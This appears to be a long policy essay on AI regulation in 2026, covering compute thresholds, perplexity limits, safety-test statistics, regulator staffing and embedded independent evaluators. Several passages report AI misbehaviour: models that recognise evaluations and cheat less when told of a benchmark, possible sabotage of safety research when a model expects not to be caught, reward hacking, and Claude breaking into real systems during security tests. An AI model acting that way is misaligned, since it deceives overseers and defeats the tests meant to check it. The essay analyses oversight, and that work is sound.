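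Some of the most capable models may already be below the American threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his warning that a 10²⁶ trigger alone can miss capable models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, Anthropic later clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the largest Claude models may still be above the threshold.

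The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. If efficiency keeps improving, they would need to lower it, because the most efficient developers no longer need 10²⁶ operations. Dean Ball's opposite complaint, that a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller developers, can also be true, because more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations as computing gets cheaper.

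Compute thresholds still have a great advantage because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. That makes the thresholds a reasonable first filter, provided the law has a second trigger, such as research spending or test results, for models they miss.

Officials also need a legal right to the figures. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable AI models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish says a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic thinks it trains models more efficiently. If so, Anthropic's support for such a rule would be good evidence that it isn't acting out of self-interest, but McCandlish admits that Anthropic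 can't see its rivals' figures.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

If computing power is a poor guide to capability, a rule could try to measure capability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers show the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

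perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave the next three words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

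In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed such limits eight days later.

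Perplexity is attractive because it sums up broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as an ordinary test. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and the test can no longer distinguish the best models.

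Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first drawback of pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table uses figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

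| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. This is a strong objection to using loss alone, and OpenAI's own loss figures support it. But Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal as based on "loss and other measurements", so the companies disagree less than they first seem to.

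Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game a limit on perplexity. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a developer could change the last stage of pretraining to make the number look worse and lose almost nothing. To make a model look worse on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. The argument is plausible, though nobody has yet had a reason to game perplexity this way.

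The third objection is that capping pretraining would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, Anthropic compared four models that went through the same later training. Misbehaviour scores in its automated audits fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly admits, because there are only four models and the one with the lowest score was also the most likely to suspect a test. Stronger pretraining is also risky because it lets models solve harder problems without writing down reasoning that a monitor could read.

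Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions would cover more of the danger, but they would also give officials more numbers to check and developers more to dispute.

A regulator would also have to make the numbers comparable. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but we can't tell from these figures which model is better, because OpenAI measured its models on its own code and Anthropic did not use that dataset. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. To set a common limit, a regulator would need to test every model on the same hidden text and use a unit that doesn't depend on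 tokens, such as loss per character.

Trends are easy to misread too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI is improving seven times faster.

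### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose a developer tests 300 times whether its model will help with something dangerous, and the model never does. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If an AI system completes 300 trials without a failure, statisticians would say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. That limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures over a million similar requests. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

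The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request may reveal little more than a single trial. An attacker will also keep looking for a request that works rather than choose requests at random.

Even many realistic trials are weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. But according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an automated judge found that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for the same model. In the post, cheema criticizes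 Anthropic for saying little about which way those choices went or how much they mattered.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and it tested only one added sentence. Still, a regulator who saw only the 7% figure could badly underestimate how often the model cheats when the prompt doesn't mention a test.

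Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) imitated a coding tool that AI company staff might use, then asked four models to help with safety research that they could have sabotaged. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests. The researchers found no sabotage but warned that a model might sabotage research only when confident it wouldn't be caught.

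A failed test is therefore usually more informative than a passed one. If a model helps design a weapon after identifying the request as a possible test, that is a bad sign, although it might have refused a request it identified as real. If it refuses during the test, the tester still has to find out whether it would refuse a customer.

### The $600 billion estimate

The trade association CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, or roughly $60 billion a year. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI, which leaves about $39 billion from all other sources.

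The adoption effect is an assumption, and changing it changes the answer:

| Size of the adoption effect | Extra tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|
| As CCIA assumes | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| Half as large | about $281 billion | about $320 billion |
| A quarter as large | about $140 billion | about $179 billion |
| None | $0 | $39 billion |

An official can do this without access to CCIA's model. Judging whether preemption would speed up adoption at all is harder. Companies might adopt AI more quickly if they had only one set of rules to follow. But customers might be slower to trust AI if they thought nobody was protecting them, and then preemption could slow adoption.

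The estimate also depends on which state laws Congress overrides. CCIA published it in November 2025, a year before Representative Trahan proposed floor preemption, which would save companies less. Because the estimate measures federal revenue, it also leaves out the harm that state laws might prevent, such as a biased hiring system rejecting an applicant. An opponent of preemption could make the opposite mistake by counting every possible harm and ignoring compliance costs.

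### Weighing costs and benefits when the odds are unknown

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer measures the chance of a house fire. An official can instead work out how much good a rule would have to do to justify its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that compulsory audits would cost developers $200 million a year and that the delays they caused would cost everyone else another $300 million. The audits would break even if

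reduction in the yearly chance of a catastrophe × damage from the catastrophe = yearly cost

| Damage from the catastrophe | Reduction needed to cover the audits alone | Reduction needed to cover audits and delays |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 points | 0.05 points |

This makes the disagreement clearer, though it doesn't prove that audits are worthwhile. An opponent might doubt that audits would prevent one $100 billion catastrophe every 200 years, or might think that delays would cost far more than $300 million. People can argue about either of those claims, unlike "safety is priceless" or "regulation kills innovation".

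Averages can also hide a difference that matters to the public. A certain loss of $500 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected cost, but many people would pay extra to avoid the second. It also matters whether a mistake is reversible. Congress can repeal a wasteful audit requirement, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model once it's released. That favours caution about irreversible releases, though delay can also do permanent harm, such as when patients die before a new treatment arrives.

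### What an official has to be able to ask

The official who drafts or applies a rule needs enough technical literacy to ask a company these questions and to notice when it hasn't answered them:

- What does this number count, and what does it leave out? A compute total may exclude reinforcement learning.
- Who measured it, and on what data? Two companies' losses may come from different texts.
- Which models would the rule cover today, and which in two years?
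- Could a developer change the number without making its model any safer?
- How many independent trials produced this result, and did the model suspect a test?
- Which assumption matters most to the conclusion, and what happens if it is half as large?
- What would the rule cost if it turned out to be unnecessary, and what would its absence cost if it turned out to be needed?

Most of these questions take no more than school mathematics to ask, but some need a specialist to answer. For example, a generalist can ask whether a developer has manipulated its pretraining loss, but would struggle to find the evidence in a training log.

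Other people involved in a rule need to know less, or different things.

| Who | What they decide | What they need to understand | What they can leave to specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Which harms to prevent, and at what cost | How the rule could miss its target, and who can update it | Exact test methods |
| Judge | What the law means, and whether evidence is reliable | What a disputed term covers, and how often a test is wrong | Which safety policy is best |
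| Voter | Whom to trust with these choices | Who pays, who is protected, and who has checked the claims | Nearly all the calculations |

A legislator who understands that training becomes more efficient every year will want an agency to be able to lower a threshold as well as raise it. The legislator doesn't need to know the formula for training operations to see why.

Judges may need more technical detail than legislators when a case depends on a definition. A developer accused of ignoring a 10²⁶-operation threshold might argue that the computing it used to produce practice problems for the model doesn't count as training. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, American federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so a judge might have to settle the point. Each side can call experts, which helps, but the judge still has to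 recognise a bad argument.

### Does technical debate favour the companies?

Some critics think this approach gives companies an advantage. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Yew and Judge showed in 2025 that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Critics worry that companies tend to win arguments about data because they hold most of it, and that a debate about measurement can hide a choice about values, such as how much risk the public should accept for faster progress.

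The world can't see what is going on inside AI labs, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says. METR had unusually good access when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take METR's conclusions partly on trust.

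The perplexity dispute also supports the second part. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure a model's capabilities, but neither loss nor a capability index determines how capable a model the public should allow. Similarly, statistics can show that 300 clean safety tests are consistent with a 1% failure rate, but not whether that rate is acceptable. It might be if a failure means bad cooking advice, but it plainly isn't if a failure means helping someone make weapons.

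But avoiding technical debate would not remove these advantages. A law that applies to "the most powerful models" still has to define them, and officials who can't write a definition will probably borrow a company's. Someone who notices that $561 billion of CCIA's estimate depends on one assumption is also better able to say that the rest of the argument is about values.

Outsiders can also do a lot once companies release data. Cotra and colleagues published their analysis two days after OpenAI released its loss figures, and Kaplan used the same figures to challenge OpenAI's proposal. Another person took a couple of days to find that adding a sentence to a prompt greatly changed Fable 5.2's behaviour. None of these critics needed the company's permission, though Kaplan had a rival company's resources.

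A committee can keep its choice of values explicit by deciding which harm it wants to prevent, and how much risk it will tolerate, before it asks companies how to measure either.

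## Do regulators have that knowledge, and on whom do they depend?

AI regulators employ only a few people who understand frontier models. In the United States and Britain, those people can test a model before release only if its developer agrees. Governments make up some of the shortfall with seconded staff, fellows, advisers and independent evaluators. Many of these outsiders have ties to AI companies or to donors with a stake in AI policy, so governments that rely on them often still depend indirectly on those companies and donors.

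### What the public AI bodies can do

| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | About $80 million a year | More than 125 staff in 2025 |
| Access to models | Developer must agree | Developer must agree | The European Commission can demand it |
| Power over a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

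The American figure comes from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Alphabet alone spent more than $10 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, an amount he himself called "insufficient".

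CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. After the White House forced out Collin Burns in April, Chris Fall took over and resigned three months later. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman would run the centre temporarily while also heading its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

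By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House's science and cybersecurity chiefs, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more attention and money. Either could happen, but outsiders can't check whether anyone has changed the centre's conclusions unless it publishes its reports.

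Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, but it too relies on companies' cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing in September 2026. The refusal didn't end the relationship, since AISI later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. But AISI has a reason to stay on good terms with companies because it needs their permission to test their models.

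EU law gives regulators the power to get technical information from AI developers. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office still needs people who can tell which documents to ask for, and its staff also have to coordinate national regulators and promote European AI.

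### What $10 million buys

Pay makes recruitment difficult. Salaries on the ordinary federal pay scale stop just below $200,000 a year. AISI has advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share-based pay alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. At that rate, CAISI's budget would cover the share awards of six people. A few very large awards to researchers may raise the average, so the gap for a typical recruit is probably smaller, but it is still large.

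Some people accept the lower pay. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government institute can let its staff compare several companies' models, which no developer can do.

Testing costs money too. Supporting a claim that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial of an AI agent used $20 of computing (an invented figure), testing that claim for one model would cost $600,000, or 6% of CAISI's budget. CAISI can't afford many such tests, so it has to rely on developers' own results for most questions.

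### What Congress lost in 1995

Congress once had its own technical advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board. The office produced about 750 reports on subjects from missile defence to genetic testing. It usually set out policy options and the evidence for each without recommending one.

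For each major study, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assembled a panel that included industry experts, academics and people the technology might affect. OTA's staff then wrote the report. Companies could supply facts and object to a draft, but they didn't control the conclusions. This let Congress use industry's knowledge while having its own staff to question what companies said.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment the next year, when it had about 140 staff and a budget of about $22 million. Opponents said it was slow, duplicated other agencies' work and leaned toward the Democrats. The complaint about speed had some merit, since a major study could take two years, and several generations of AI models can now be released in that time. The House also cut its committee staff by about a third in 1995, so committees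 lost some of their own advisers too.

No single body took over the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members of Congress, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) opened a science and technology team in 2019 that grew to more than 100 people. GAO's technology assessments resemble OTA's, but its staff also audit federal programmes, and it has no equivalent of OTA's board of legislators.

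Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by paying for it. The House approved $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final budget left it out. That year, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service instead. An OTA today could have told members how much of CCIA's $600 billion estimate depended on one assumption, but it could not have made OpenAI hand over a training log.

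### Small staffs in the states

State legislatures have even less help, although they wrote the first American laws on frontier safety. The National Conference of State Legislatures has estimated that full-time legislatures average about 1,250 staff and the most part-time ones about 160. These staff cover every subject from schools to roads. New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year.

A short-staffed legislator may welcome a ready-made bill. In 2024 The Record reported that Workday, which sells personnel software that uses AI, had helped draft bills on automated decisions in several states. Workday would have known how such software works, but it also stood to gain from a law that matched its existing practices, and a part-time legislator might not have noticed where the bill did so.

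States can also share the work of learning about AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank funded partly by technology companies, convened a group of state legislators from across the country to discuss AI bills. Such a group can save 40 legislatures from each learning the same things, but it also gives whoever runs it a chance to set the agenda in all of them.

Some legislators have technical expertise themselves. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at the data company Palantir. The California Council on Science and Technology places scientists with doctorates in the state's legislature for a year at a time. But California's most influential technical advice on frontier AI came from the outside group that Governor Newsom appointed after his veto, and one of its leaders had a start-up backed by a16z.

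### Secondments, fellowships and advisory boards

A 1970 law lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to American federal agencies and keep paying their salaries, so an agency can get a specialist it could not afford. For-profit companies cannot take part, but a computer scientist on loan may return to a laboratory that needs an AI developer's money or computing power, which gives the scientist a reason not to upset that developer while at the agency.

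Fellowships put outsiders in congressional offices, usually for about a year. In 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It also reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in Congress and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

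As with research grants, the funder of either programme can support people who already agree with it, without telling fellows what to think. An office that accepts a free specialist may then hear more about the funder's concerns than about other harms. Legislators would have fewer AI specialists without these programmes, so the sensible precaution is for each office to disclose who pays its fellows and keep them from working on matters that affect the funder.

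The conflict of interest is more visible on advisory boards. The Department of Homeland Security's AI safety board, formed in 2024, included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, along with academics and civil rights leaders. President Trump has asked his science and technology council, co-chaired by the venture capitalist David Sacks, for a report on AI's risks. The EU's AI Act instead provides for a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI developers and can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

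Governments also use tests built by companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test Scale AI built to help agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. CAISSI would struggle to match Scale's experience in building tests. But Scale also supplies data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Nothing suggests that these ties affected DualChem, but an agency that relies on the test should have its own chemist who can look for what the test misses.

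### The terms for independent evaluators

A few private organisations do much of the outside testing of frontier models. METR assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm, Apollo Research studies whether they secretly work against their developers, and Transluce examines behaviour such as deception. Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it works.

For years these groups mostly tested models that were nearly ready for release. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release. Apollo Research now argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this testing comes too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, as in the Hugging Face breach. It also points out that the danger depends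 partly on the company's monitoring, which a test of the model alone can't assess. Apollo stands to get more work if developers agree, but the Hugging Face example supports its argument.

Access improved during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read those models' raw reasoning. Freedom to publish grew more slowly. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

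In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised something similar. In private, both companies sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They feared that embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure could leave too few evaluators for all the developers.

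The table sets out the terms that the two companies agreed in October and November.

| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Its assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Redactions in set categories, but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
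| METR at OpenAI | Samples and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Its own findings | The agreed scope and redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Findings on released models only | Approval of staff, further access and redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | The agreed scope and redactions |

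*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced METR's access. Anthropic can redact information such as customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

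OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lets the company ask to delay a report's publication. A short delay makes sense if the report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but a long one could keep a finding from the public until after the model's release.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal with OpenAI. Those limits are considerable. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor often failed, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo would have to find the evidence elsewhere or say only that OpenAI had declined.

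OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read it. It won't be public, even though the strongest internal models are the ones that worried many of OpenAI's employees.

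### What access has revealed

METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report shows what even limited access can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's staff had employee-like access. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

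The internal version contained examples missing from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an equally skilled reader of the public version might have been too reassured. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. That counts in the company's favour, though a reviewer who knows about a veto may be more careful from the start.

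With fuller access in November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR thought they might have, though it agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research had been low in July. In its wider assessment of research at the company, METR could at least publish a table showing which important evidence Anthropic's redactions let it discuss and which they didn't. Some doubt remained even with this access. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it.

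Preparing for an outsider's visit can itself uncover problems. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering material METR had requested, staff came across a set of transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might eventually have noticed the missing set without METR's request.

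### Who pays, who chooses and who can end it

Evaluators are funded in different ways. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR has relied mainly on donations. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, so it has two reasons to please Anthropic. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates.

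Bond ratings offer some evidence that who pays an evaluator can affect its judgments. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two firms' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's before it switched to charging companies, then rose to match them. This history is a good reason to prefer evaluators whose income doesn't come from the developer, though Accenture's reports may turn out to be tough.

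Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. A developer could pick a lenient evaluator, or one whose methods are unlikely to find its problems. OpenAI does not appear to have done this. Mowshowitz thinks it picked four credible groups, though he compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

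Personal ties are harder to avoid than payments. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Cultural capture could develop under these conditions. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is evidence that it hasn't so far, and METR deserves credit for making the ties public.

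Gyges makes a stronger argument about power. METR has too few people to watch a whole company, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. Even that legal protection is not enough to keep examiners independent. In 2009, after the financial crisis, Columbia finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. His report found that supervisors were often too deferential to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. METR's employees will share offices with Anthropic's and have less authority than those examiners did.

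### Would more experts in government help?

A regulator with its own specialists can choose its own questions, compare several developers and notice when one changes its account. Staff who stay for years also remember what companies promised before. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, employs doctors and statisticians who reanalyse companies' trial data, and it can refuse to approve a drug.

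Drug companies pay much of the cost of drug review through fees set under a 1992 law, but they don't choose their reviewers. The fees came with review deadlines, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Even an AI agency with expert staff could miss safety problems if it had to judge a new model every few weeks.

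The usual worry is that regulators' specialists come from the industry and go back to it. AISI's Irving came from two frontier developers, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, later joined Anthropic. In a 2016 study of FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs, Bien and Prasad found that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency later worked for or advised drug companies. This doesn't show that any of the 15 had been lenient, since drug companies are the main employers of people with their skills.

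Studies of officials' conduct give mixed results. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, were on the whole tougher in enforcement cases if they later joined law firms that defended clients against the agency. An enforcement lawyer can impress a future employer by winning cases, while a patent examiner has less opportunity to do that and can please an applicant by granting the patent.

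AI testers could resemble either group. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw that a developer missed has shown a skill developers hire for, but someone who decides whether a vague safety plan is adequate might earn more goodwill by approving it. The worry about future jobs is therefore strongest where officials have a lot of discretion and outsiders can't see their reasoning.

Hiring more technical staff also leaves regulators partly dependent on the companies. CAISSI could double its technical staff and still see only what OpenAI agreed to show it. The EU's AI Office has the power to demand evidence but may lack the people to examine it.

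## What does the public understand about AI, and does it matter for policy?

Most Americans know what a chatbot does, but far fewer know how it produces an answer. People who use AI daily do little better on tests of AI knowledge than everyone else. Most Americans also want strict regulation, and there is little evidence that they want it because they misunderstand the technology. People with higher test scores are often more wary of AI.

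### Measuring AI literacy

*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) defines AI literacy as a set of skills that lets people evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it as a tool. It draws on 150 documents, including university syllabuses and opinion polls, and concludes that most people don't need to know how to program. The skills include recognising which products use AI, knowing what AI does well and badly, and imagining what it might do in future.

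The list doesn't quite cover the technical literacy an official needs. Someone could be good at everything on it and not know what a compute threshold does. Parts of it also go out of date quickly. In 2020, Long and Magerko wrote that humans were still better at most tasks requiring creativity or the transfer of knowledge, which is doubtful now.

Researchers measure people's understanding of AI by asking them to rate it themselves or by giving them a test. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026), a study of teachers, used both methods. The teachers rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", and the test gave them problems set in a classroom.

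Self-ratings and tests of AI knowledge give very different results. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that had used both and found a correlation of 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All three came from one research programme and tested German-speaking adults, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, a survey in which people say they understand AI is weak evidence that they do, and most of the scales in use by 2024 relied on self-ratings.

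Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found the same gap in an American survey, in which 59% of adults said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents scored 48% on average, about what guessing would produce if everyone had to choose an answer. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

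### Common misconceptions

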